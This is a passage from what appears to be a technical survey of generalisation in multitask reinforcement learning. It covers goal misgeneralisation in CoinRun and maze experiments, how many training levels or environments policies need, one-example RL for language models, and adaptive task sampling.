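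Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem in general, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is. An agent should act decisively in a maze like those it trained on and explore in an unfamiliar one.

In one experiment, PPO trained on only 50 mazes, and its return on new mazes fell during training until it was lower than that of its initial random policy. LEEP, which trains several policies on different resamples of the levels, penalises disagreement between them, and keeps any action that at least one of them favours, avoided this decline. With 200 training levels, it also beat PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. An ensemble trained without the penalty gained less, so the improvement didn't come just from having several policies.

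### What the policy can know about θ

This kind of uncertainty shrinks as training tasks accumulate, but another kind remains because the policy's input doesn't distinguish the tasks. Suppose a fault reverses a robot's motors in half of the tasks, so a command to go forwards drives it backwards. If the policy sees only the current state, any progress it makes with normal wiring becomes an equal setback with reversed wiring. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) proves that no such policy can achieve a high average return here. The result doesn't cover policies that use their history, which could detect the fault after one move.

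Some families of tasks have no such conflicts. Benjamins and colleagues show that for any two tasks, either one blind policy is optimal in both or the best action differs in some state reachable in both. The tasks in which an agent may slip on its way to a goal have no such state, since the agent should always walk towards the goal.

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the severity of these conflicts for tasks that differ only in their rewards. They call the measure Task Distribution Relevance. For a state $s$ it is

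$$D(s)=\mathbb E_\theta\big[\max_a Q^*_\theta(s,a)\big]-\max_a \mathbb E_\theta\big[Q^*_\theta(s,a)\big],$$

where $Q^*_\theta(s,a)$ is the return in task $\theta$ from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It is zero if one action is best in every task. They prove that a blind policy's average return falls short of the ideal by at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average of $D$ over the states it visits.

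Suppose an agent walks along an endless line. In half of the tasks it earns 1 for each step to the right and loses 1 for each step to the left, and in the other half the rewards are reversed. With $\gamma=0.9$, the best possible return is 10. In every state, the better action is worth 10 and the worse one 8, so $D=10-9=1$, and a blind policy loses at least 10, which leaves an average return of at most 0. Remembering past states and actions doesn't help, because each step moves the agent the same way in both kinds of task. A policy that also remembers its rewards finds the better direction after one step, and its expected return is 9. Ying and colleagues prove that whenever only the rewards differ, a history of states and actions gives no advantage over the current state. If the dynamics differ, as with cart-poles, such a history can reveal the task.

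Policies with different inputs were trained on two sets of simulated robot tasks, where the maximum return is 1,000. In one set, two versions of cart-pole have the same optimal actions, so $D$ is zero. In the other, a two-legged robot has to run forwards, run backwards, flip forwards or flip backwards.

| Input (algorithm) | Two cart-pole tasks | Four conflicting tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Current observation (CURL) | 995 | 230 |
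| Past observations and actions (Dreamer) | 974 | 241 |
| The same plus rewards (MAMBA) | 995 | 376 |
| The same, trained to tell tasks apart (TAD-SC) | 983 | 589 |

An average of 230 to 241 over the four conflicting tasks is about what a policy would get by mastering one and failing the other three. Giving CURL only its most recent reward barely changed its score on these tasks (236), because a single reward doesn't identify the task. Remembering rewards helps, but the network also has to learn to use them. On a set of walking tasks, MAMBA scored lower (437) than Dreamer (722), even though MAMBA had more information.

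When Ying and colleagues trained on four target running speeds and tested on two others, Dreamer's score fell from 250 to 3, while a variant called TAD-CE fell only from 937 to 910. Two test tasks are very few, but a larger experiment with 100 training speeds and 30 test speeds gave similar results. Returns in that experiment are negative, and closer to zero is better. TAD-CE scored −49 in training and −47 on the test speeds, compared with −151 and −169 for Dreamer.

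TAD-CE uses one-hot labels, which are lists of $N$ numbers, all 0 except for a 1 in the position of the current task. It learns to predict the label from its history, so it doesn't need one as input on a new task. A policy that receives the label as input can act differently on every training task, which removes any conflict between them. But it can't use this input on task $N+1$, because the list has no position for it. If the designer adds one, its weights will be untrained. Reusing a training task's label makes the policy treat the new task as that one. The labels also don't indicate which tasks are alike, because any two are equally far apart. The labels for poles of length 0.45 and 0.50 are as far apart as those for poles of length 0.05 and 0.50. The random seed that generates a game level has the same defect, because it carries no information about the level's content, as Benjamins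 and colleagues note.

A conditioned policy avoids this because it receives $\theta$ itself, and similar actions usually work for nearby values of $\theta$. In practice, conditioning has mixed effects. Benjamins and colleagues added the varying physical constants to the observations of standard algorithms. For a simulated walker in a fluid of varying viscosity, this made learning faster and more stable and raised the final return. On unseen viscosities, only the agent given viscosity alone avoided a large drop. The agent also given all the unchanging constants did not. For a pendulum of varying length, conditioning made no meaningful difference to the mean return. The conditioned agent did better on some unseen lengths, and the unconditioned agent did much better on others.

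On cart-pole, the conditioned agent coped better when the time between control steps was long, but the blind agent did much better when pole length and gravity varied together. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of length and gravity cancel out, which would make the extra inputs a distraction. This is plausible because how fast an upright pole starts to tip depends on the ratio of gravity to length. Neither agent reliably handled new combinations of familiar values. Biedenkapp describes how to feed $\theta$ into a network as an unsettled design choice.

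In many applications nobody can measure $\theta$, so the policy has to infer it. Röder and colleagues added an encoder to a world model, a network that learns to predict how the environment responds to actions. The encoder compresses a short window of recent observations and actions into a small vector. It trains by predicting the next observation, so the vector has to capture whatever affects the motion, such as gravity. In one task, a robot has to swing a ball on a string into a cup, and training used gravity between 4.9 and 14.7 and string lengths between 0.15 and 0.45.

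Within these ranges, all the methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 out of 1, including a recurrent world model without the encoder, so memory alone was enough on familiar values. When both gravity and string length were outside the ranges, the model with the encoder scored 0.37. Two models that received the true values scored 0.23 and 0.28, and the recurrent model scored about 0.20. Röder and colleagues suggest that the models given the true values overfitted to the values they saw in training.

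All these scores are low, and a model given the true values sometimes did better than the encoder. On a walking robot observed through images, it scored 0.777 outside the training ranges, compared with 0.758 for the encoder. Röder and colleagues also trained the encoder in two ways. Each worked better in a different environment, so quoting the better result each time makes the method look slightly stronger than either version alone.

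A policy may also learn to ignore information about the task. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a paper on training language models as agents, analyses a problem with two actions, each correct for one of two kinds of task. The model's preference for an action is a task-dependent term plus a fixed bias. If one action is correct in 90% of the training tasks, always choosing it earns 90% of the reward. The paper proves that a basic policy-gradient algorithm learns to use the task information if the two kinds of task are balanced closely enough. Otherwise, the policy learns a habit that generalises poorly when the mix of tasks changes.

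### Competently pursuing the wrong goal

An agent's habit can be more complex than a single action, and can look like a goal. In CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels, an agent earns its only reward by collecting a coin while avoiding enemies and lava. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was placed elsewhere, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. Its skills had generalised, but it used them to pursue a goal that had only coincided with reward during training. This is called goal misgeneralisation, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

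A success rate can hide a failure to generalise. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 levels and was then tested on levels where the coin had been moved. It collected the coin in 59% of them, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to lie on its path, and kept running to the right past the others.

Sampling more levels of the original kind doesn't help, since the coin is at the right end in all of them. The policy may have a tiny generalisation gap and pass every certificate in the previous section, because those use held-out tasks from the same distribution. Training levels need to vary the coin's position, but they don't have to cover every possible position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

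*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) analyses training in which the informative levels are rare but not absent. In its example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the cheese is somewhere else. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner has an average return at most $\alpha$ below the optimum. No training algorithm finds the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of it. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, the algorithm may produce the policy that always goes to the corner. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which policies the network learns most easily.

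Minimax-regret training replaces the fixed distribution with an adversary that chooses the levels where the policy has the highest regret, and the policy learns to reduce it. Regret is the best possible return on a level minus the policy's return. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary would select those levels more often. If the policy observes the whole level, some policy is optimal everywhere and has zero regret. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax solution therefore has an expected return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible under any distribution of levels. If the policy can't observe everything, the guarantee weakens by the amount of regret that no single policy could avoid.

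Regret also works better here than return as the adversary's objective. An adversary that minimises return could choose levels in which the cheese is unreachable. No policy can earn reward in those levels, so training on them is useless. Their regret is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret would not favour them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with $\alpha$ between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 in the cheese maze and two other grid worlds: a dish maze, where the cheese is usually on a dish, and a key world, where the mouse collects keys to open chests. They compared training on a fixed distribution with two methods that approximate the adversary. PLR⊥ stores high-regret levels and replays them, and ACCEL also makes random edits to them. With the fixed distribution, the policy pursued the wrong goal in the cheese maze and the key world unless at least about 10% of the levels were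 informative. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. In the cheese maze, both adversarial methods succeeded with 1%, and some versions with less.

How well the adversary works depends on its estimate of the regret. Calculating regret exactly requires the best possible return on each level, which is usually unknown. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues computed the regret exactly, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three worlds at every positive $\alpha$ they tried. A practical estimate instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved so far on the level. In the key world, the agent rarely opened many chests by chance in the informative levels, so this estimate was too low and the adversary missed those levels. As a result, ACCEL did worse in that world than training on the fixed distribution.

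An adversary that only replays levels can't help if informative levels never occur in the training distribution, as in the original CoinRun. ACCEL prevented the failure at $\alpha=0$ when its edits could move the cheese away from its usual place. The approach also assumes the reward function is correct on these rare levels, where designers are least likely to have checked it.

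## How many training tasks does it take in practice?

A large set of training tasks is harder to memorise than a small one, so several experiments measure how many tasks a policy must train on before it does as well on new tasks as on its training tasks. The most informative experiments vary only the number of training tasks, $N$, and keep the algorithm and the number of training steps fixed.

### Platform games and mazes

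Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, designed CoinRun for this purpose. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so there are always new levels for testing. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a new random level in every episode. Each agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps, and they repeated the experiment five times with new sets of levels. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, for a small three-layer network and a deeper one.

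| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The unlimited agent played about 2 million levels. With the same number of plays, an agent with 100 training levels would play each one about 20,000 times, which is enough to memorise it, and an agent with 16,000 would play each one about 125 times. As the number of training levels grew, the small network solved a smaller share of them and a larger share of new levels.

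The deeper network needed fewer training levels. With 1,000 levels it solved 84.8% of new ones, while the small network needed 8,000 to do about as well (84.0%). With 100 levels, the two did equally poorly. Even with unlimited levels, the small network's success rate was 8 percentage points lower than the deeper one's. With 8,000 or more levels, the deeper network's success rates on training and new levels differed by less than one percentage point. The counting bound described earlier is still uninformative at 8,000 tasks.

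The number of levels needed varies between games. In a second game, the agent searches a random maze and sees only the 9 by 9 patch of cells around it. The gap was 24 points with 1,000 mazes, 12 points with 16,000 and 1 point with 64,000. Increasing the number of mazes sixteenfold only halved the gap, whereas it would have fallen to a quarter if it shrank as $1/\sqrt N$, like ordinary sampling error. The next fourfold increase cut it by a factor of about 12. Extrapolating from the first part of this curve would greatly overestimate how many mazes are needed.

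The third game, CoinRun-Platforms, has larger levels with many coins, and its agents trained for 2 billion steps. Agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. With 6,400 training levels, the scores were 11.7 and 11.4, so the gap had almost closed. Unlimited training levels still raised the score on new levels to 15.9, about 40% higher. Adding levels can therefore improve performance on new levels even after the gap has almost closed.

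The training score in that game fell and then rose as levels were added, from 14.0 to 10.4 to 16.0. In supervised learning, it usually only falls. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that levels of varying difficulty act as a curriculum, and that skills learned on some training levels help on others. Training had not converged after 2 billion steps. With unlimited levels, the score levelled off at about 20 after roughly 6 billion steps, so part of the remaining shortfall came from incomplete optimisation.

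### Procgen and its 200-level convention

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment on the 16 games of Procgen, with 100 to 100,000 training levels per game and 200 million steps. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, once the training set was large enough, the training score again rose as levels were added.

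They also tested what happens when levels always come in the same order, as in many older game benchmarks. Each episode began on the first level, and the agent had to complete each level to reach the next. Agents became competent on the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When the researchers then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

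Larger networks helped here too. Multiplying the number of channels in each layer by 2 or 4 raised scores both with unlimited levels and with a fixed set of 500. The small network from the CoinRun experiment almost completely failed to train.

A run of 200 million steps on one game took about 24 hours on a GPU, so repeating the whole curve for every new algorithm would take a lot of compute. Cobbe and colleagues therefore recommended testing with 500 levels, or with 200 levels and 25 million steps on an easier setting. The easier version became common practice, and *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it. Later Procgen results mostly compare methods at this fixed $N$. Raileanu and Fergus's agent, for example, beat PPO on new levels after training on 200. Such gains show that a better method can partly replace additional levels, but they don't show how many levels would be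 enough.

### Inside and outside the training ranges

In all these experiments, the new levels came from the same generator as the training levels. Packer and colleagues designed their protocol to separate such tests from tests outside the training ranges. Each of their six control problems has three versions. Version D fixes the physical constants at their default values, so it is a single task. Version R draws every constant from a range around its default at each reset. Version E draws every constant from just above or just below that range. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the torso density is 1,000 in D, between 750 and 1,250 in R, and either between 500 and 750 or between 1,250 and 1,500 in E.

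They report three success rates. "Default" is the rate when training and testing on D, and "interpolation" is the rate when training and testing on R. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of the rates for training on D and testing on R, training on D and testing on E, and training on R and testing on E. The table shows averages over the six problems, in per cent. A2C is another standard policy-gradient algorithm.

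| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| RL² with A2C | 46 | 46 | 34 |

Varying the constants in training was enough for A2C and PPO to do fairly well on new constants from the same ranges. Sometimes a policy trained on R even did better on D than a policy trained on D itself, which resembles the rising training scores in the games. These results are averages, and scores varied widely between problems. On cart-pole, A2C scored 100% in interpolation and 94% in extrapolation. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, PPO scored 86% in the default test, 40% in interpolation and 10% in extrapolation.

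The extrapolation figure mixes the effect of too few training tasks with the effect of unfamiliar values, because two of its three parts come from policies trained on a single task. It is also a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to the worst result. Success rates of 90%, 90% and 10%, for example, have a geometric mean of 43% but an ordinary mean of 63%. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on D would struggle in R and fail in E. The experiment shows which algorithms cope better, but the size of the drop reflects how the ranges were chosen.

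Drawing more tasks from R can't produce any of the values in E, so the number of tasks isn't what limits performance there.

### Millions of physics puzzles, thousands of robots

Cart-poles differ in two or three constants. Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (*Kinetix*, 2024) trained one policy on a much broader family of tasks, tens of millions of randomly generated two-dimensional physics puzzles. Each puzzle combines circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters, and the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one but not a red one. The policy observes the position, mass and friction of every part, so nothing about the task is hidden. Each training run lasted 5 billion steps.

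The test used 74 hand-built puzzles, including versions of cart-pole, pinball and a walking robot. The policy hadn't trained on any of them, although the generator could in principle have produced them. It soon solved most of the small puzzles zero-shot, but it solved only some of the medium ones and made slow, uneven progress on the large ones. It also learned to steer unfamiliar bodies towards a target, and did well with a hand-built car but less well with randomly assembled bodies.

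Most random puzzles are either trivial or impossible, so the policy received less useful training than the number of puzzles suggests. The training algorithm discards the impossible ones, and Matthews and colleagues think that larger puzzles are more often impossible. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of $N$, because the number of puzzles grows with the number of training steps. The rise in the test curve therefore reflects both more tasks and more practice.

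A few thousand tasks can be enough when the family is narrower. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers on thousands of traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. In 10,000 held-out scenes, the drivers reached their goals 99.8% of the time, with collisions and departures from the road below 0.8% combined. The drivers were only partly robust on scenes unlike the recorded ones.

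Studies of robot bodies treat each body as a task. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) varies how many of about 1,000 simulated robots are used to train a single walking policy. Policies trained on more bodies did better on held-out ones, which the paper calls preliminary evidence for a scaling law. *OmniAct* (2026) also found that more training bodies improved performance on held-out simulated robots. Adding a graph of the robot's structure to the policy's input helped only slightly on robots similar to the training ones, but appeared to matter much more on robots further from the training distribution. The paper concludes that training on many bodies is enough for robots similar to those in training.

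Some methods benefit more from additional training tasks than others. In an experiment with 20 repetitions, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained several agents on different numbers of tasks and tested them outside the training distribution. The planning agent Skipper and a simpler baseline improved consistently with more tasks, while two other planners, LEAP and Director, behaved much as they had with 50 tasks. With only one training task, Skipper performed poorly even on that task. It has to separate what stays constant within a task from what changes, and it probably can't learn to do this from a single task.

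### One maths problem

A language model trained by reinforcement learning is also one policy for many tasks. The task parameter is the problem in the prompt, and the actions are the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model writes. In a common set-up, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. The agents above start from random weights, but this policy has already learned from a large amount of text.

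In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on very small sets of maths problems. The table gives its percentage accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, and its average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH500.

| Training problems | MATH500 | Average of six benchmarks |
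|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| 2 | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Training on 7,500 problems gave an average of 36.7%, so the curve is almost flat from one problem to several thousand.

One of the training problems that worked well asks for a wind speed, given a formula for the pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually got every step right before the last, a cube root. In 58% of its attempts it answered 12.7, which is correct to one decimal place. The answer key has 12.8, which the model gave in 6% of its attempts. The problem probably didn't teach the model much mathematics.

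Most of the gain came from the model learning to present its answers in the expected format. The conference version of *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* reports that only 8.6 points of the 37.6-point rise on MATH500, and 7.0 points of the 18.1-point rise in the average, went beyond format correction. Wang and colleagues report that format also accounts for a similarly large part of the gain from the full training set.

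In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the reward and trained the model only to make its outputs more varied. Its accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 27.4 points. The training problem can't have taught the model to solve the test problems, because the model received no feedback on which answers were right. They take their results as support for the view that the base model already had much of the ability.

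They found the most effective problems by first training on all 1,209 and ranking them by how much their success rates varied, so the selection used the full set. This is a limited drawback, because almost every problem they tried raised accuracy on MATH500 by about 30 points or more. The exceptions were problems so hard that the model rarely earned a reward.

The usual signs of overfitting were also weaker than in the games. The model solved its single training problem nearly every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising, and the average gained 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish with a correct calculation inside it, but its answers to the test problems stayed readable and accurate.

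Training on more problems of one kind can even lower a model's score on other kinds. On ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions, the untrained model scored 48.0%. It scored 42.2% after training on 1,209 maths problems and 55.8% after training on one problem.

### Transfer between families of problems

The starting model already has many abilities, so a stricter test is whether training on some kinds of problems helps with other kinds. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 programs that generate problems in algebra, logic, geometry, games and other areas, and check the answers. Each program has adjustable settings, such as polynomial degree or the number of nodes in a graph, so its problems form a family with a known task parameter.

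Difficulty settings can change results a lot. On code problems, switching from easy to hard settings cut accuracy by 72% for o3-mini and 62% for DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 reasoning models.

They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on several kinds of problem from one area and tested it on a held-out kind from the same area. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. The last two gains are small for three runs on 50 problems, where 3.3 points is about five more correct answers across all three runs.

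Training on one area and testing on another sometimes gave larger gains. Training on algorithmic problems raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised algebra accuracy by 21.8 points, although the model had barely learned to solve the games, so skills learned from them are unlikely to explain the gain. Better formatting or more careful reasoning in general seems more plausible. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both models tested got slightly worse.

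On established tests, the same kind of training raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH from 48.5% to 58.2%. It raised a similar-sized Llama model's score only from 45.1% to 46.2%, a gain close to the measurement error. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, both models gained 0.5 points, which is well within the error.

These experiments vary the kind of training problem, not the number of problems. *REASONING GYM* can generate new problems without limit, so its models probably never ran out of fresh tasks within a family, but they did face new families. The same distinction appears in agents that act over many steps, such as language models that operate software. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that reinforcement learning considerably improved such agents in the environments they trained in but often lowered their success in others. Pretraining therefore doesn't remove the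 difference between interpolation and extrapolation that Packer and colleagues measured, and reinforcement learning can weaken abilities that the policy gained from pretraining.

### Counting environments

Studies of language-model agents often count environments instead of tasks. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between collecting more trajectories, adding tasks and adding environments. A new task changes the objective, such as which item to buy in an online shop. A new environment changes how the agent interacts, for example by providing different tools or rules. One environment can contain thousands of tasks, so a study with 100 environments isn't comparable to a CoinRun study with 100 levels.

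The number of available environments has grown quickly. *RLVE* (2025) provides 400 for training language models to reason. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes steady gains from adding environments in EnvScaler, a set of 191 software environments, but argues that whether adding more helps depends on how diverse they are.

*Agent-World* (2026) covers one of the widest ranges, from 0 to 1,978 training environments. Over that range, the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The largest gains came between 10 and 100 environments and between 100 and 500, with smaller gains after that. The score on the web search test rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the improvement in the average.

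*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) trained agents to use graphical interfaces on 240, 480 and 969 generated environments and tested them on 149 others. Success rose steadily with the number of training environments, and the paper proposes generating more to continue the trend. Three points over a fourfold range are weak evidence that it would continue, especially since the *Agent-World* curve flattened after about 500. The test environments also came from the same generation method as the training ones, so the result measures interpolation.

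Adding training environments does not always improve performance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, collected 200 environments in which a model must act on images. When they increased the number used in training but kept the total amount of computing fixed, performance fluctuated and sometimes fell. The table gives results on held-out environments for models with 4 and 8 billion weights. The first figure in each cell is the percentage success rate on single-step problems, and the second is the normalised return on multi-step problems.

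| Training environments | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 / 9.5 | 16.3 / 11.2 |
| 30, sampled evenly across categories | 17.9 / 7.1 | 20.8 / 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 / 8.3 | 19.6 / 12.5 |
| 30, chosen for coverage and compatibility | 21.0 / 12.2 | 23.2 / 17.0 |

On single-step problems, training on 30 sampled environments worked at least as well as training on all 200, and training on 30 carefully chosen ones worked better than either. On multi-step problems, the smaller model did worse after training on all 200 than before any training. One possible reason is that the training budget was fixed, so each of the 200 environments got only 15% of the training it would get in a set of 30. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training on some environments may have been incomplete.

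Conflict between environments is another possible reason. With text observations, one model trained on all the environments did only 1.3% worse than separate models for each. With image observations of the same environments, it did 10.7% worse, and the training gradients of some pairs of environments pointed in strongly opposed directions. The tasks followed the same rules in both versions, so the harder observations must have caused the additional conflict.

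### More tasks, more variety or more data

Adding tasks usually adds data and training time as well. Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, separated some of these effects by generating 458,752 tasks and training 849 models on different subsets. A language model wrote 64 apps for purposes such as shopping, music and finance, with 10,472 functions that an agent can call. A training set contains $A$ apps, $T$ instructions per app and $S$ starting databases per instruction, so

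$$N = A\cdot T\cdot S.$$

At a fixed $N$, the researchers can compare having many apps with few instructions each to having few apps with many instructions each. They can also add irrelevant entries to the databases, which makes each task harder without changing $N$.

As the budget $N$ grew, new apps became more valuable than additional instructions for the same apps. Repeating an instruction with a different database also became more valuable than writing a new instruction, and harder databases helped more. The trade-off resembles the one between tasks and rollouts in testing, where repeated rollouts reduce only one source of error. Here, the model learns little about using an unfamiliar app from more instructions for apps it has already trained on.

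They then fitted a formula that predicts the score on outside benchmarks from the size of the model, the amount of computing and the composition of the training set. They fitted it without the runs in the top quarter of computing, some of which used 16 times as much as any run in the fit. On these runs, the formula's average error was 0.029 on a normalised score, while a formula that used only the number of tasks predicted poorly, with an average error of 0.171.

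Reinforcement learning on every subset would have taken too much compute, so the models learned to imitate successful runs by a stronger model. The results show which tasks carry useful information, but not how hard the solutions are to discover by trial and error. Each task contributed one run to the training data, so raising $N$ also added data, and only comparisons at a fixed $N$ isolate the effect of task variety.

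*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on 25,000 real programming problems with reinforcement learning on 20,000 generated ones spread over four types of exercise. The model trained on the smaller, more varied set did better on mathematics benchmarks, which were outside both training sets. It was also more likely to solve a new programming problem at least once in ten attempts. However, the two sets differed in the source of their problems as well as their variety, so either could explain the result.

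Network size also sets a limit. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) increased the number of control tasks for one policy from 10 to 160. Scores fell by about 20% for existing methods and by 12.3% for a network with more "experts", groups of weights that each handle part of the tasks. Adding experts improved scores by 11% to 12% with 80 and 160 tasks, but adding still more eventually stopped helping.

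*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines data and network size separately for a policy trained on up to 200 control tasks. The paper's method, MR.Q, gained more from larger networks than another method, Newt, and was less sensitive to network size. It also had a substantially better zero-shot score on 28 unseen tasks. Poor generalisation that seems to come from too few training tasks may be partly due to the network or training method, as with Skipper and the deeper CoinRun network.

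## Which changes to training help on unseen tasks?

A policy's return on unseen tasks equals its return on the training tasks minus the generalisation gap, so a change to training can help by raising the training return or by shrinking the gap. In Packer and colleagues' tests, adding EPOpt to PPO raised the interpolation score by 14 points and the extrapolation score by 11, so it improved the policy overall but did not reduce the drop in score outside the training ranges. Raileanu and Fergus's separate policy and value networks raised Procgen scores in training, and by twice as much on new levels, which suggests that the change improved both learning and transfer.

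### Sampling hard tasks more often

Most multitask training gives every task the same number of episodes, so easy tasks get more practice than they need and hard ones too little. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026) propose a sampler called DRATS to correct this. Each task $i$ has a target return $J_i^{\text{ref}}$, and its return gap is the policy's shortfall from that target:

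$$g_i(w)=\max\big(J_i^{\text{ref}}-J_i(\pi_w),\,0\big).$$

The objective is to make the largest of these shortfalls as small as possible, $\min_w\max_i g_i(w)$. A sampler that always chose the worst task would let the policy forget the others, and would have no data to measure their shortfalls. DRATS therefore adds a penalty for straying from uniform sampling. The best sampling probabilities are then

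$$q_i=\frac{e^{\eta g_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta g_j}}.$$

If three tasks have return gaps of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they receive 47%, 32% and 21% of the episodes with $\eta=1$. With $\eta=5$, they receive 87%, 12% and 2%. The algorithm approaches these probabilities gradually. After each batch, it estimates the return on every task, multiplies each task's probability by a factor that grows with its return gap, rescales the probabilities, and enforces a minimum for every task. The policy then takes an ordinary PPO step.

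Corrado and colleagues prove that the worst task's return gap, averaged over $T$ rounds, comes within a multiple of $1/\sqrt T$ of the smallest achievable value. The proof assumes a learner that does almost as well over the $T$ rounds as the best fixed weights. They cite online gradient descent as one such learner, but its guarantee requires convex losses. The return gap is not a convex function of a network's weights, so the theorem helps motivate the method for neural networks but does not guarantee the bound.

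On six simulated robots, the policy learned both of the hardest tasks only when trained with DRATS. DRATS gave Ant, a four-legged walker, 40% to 70% of the sampling probability for the first 50 million steps. The other samplers gave it about 30%, and the policy made no progress on it. On a set of 50 robot-arm tasks, DRATS put two to three times as much probability on hard tasks as the alternatives did, and the policy reached much higher returns on them. One alternative favoured tasks with fast recent progress, and another favoured tasks with large errors in the value network's predictions. Neither did better than uniform sampling on the robot-arm tasks, because both signals tended to pick out the easier ones.

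These results are all for the training tasks, and the policy also receives a one-hot task label, which it could not use on a new task. The experiments show that DRATS raises training return, mostly on the hardest tasks, but they do not measure generalisation. Uneven sampling could even widen the generalisation gap, because a weighted average over tasks is about as noisy as a plain average over $1/\sum_i q_i^2$ tasks, where $q_i$ is the share of episodes spent on task $i$. If a sampler spends half of its episodes on 10 out of 200 levels and spreads the rest evenly, this number is 38.

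The evidence for a benefit on new levels comes from regret-based samplers. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese maze, these samplers taught the mouse the intended goal with far fewer informative levels than fixed sampling needed. When DRATS sets its target to the highest return seen so far, its return gap is close to Abdel Sadek and colleagues' practical estimate of regret, so it can also overlook tasks that the agent has never solved. For the robot-arm tasks, Corrado and colleagues instead start the target at the highest possible return. With randomly generated levels, this would cause a different problem, because an impossible level would always have a large return gap and the sampler would keep assigning episodes to it.

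### Maximising the return on the worst tasks

If a few tasks are hopeless, a policy trained for the single worst task learns nothing useful. Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, use a less extreme objective, the mean return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb E_\theta\big[J_\theta(\pi)\;\big|\;J_\theta(\pi)\le q_\alpha\big].$$

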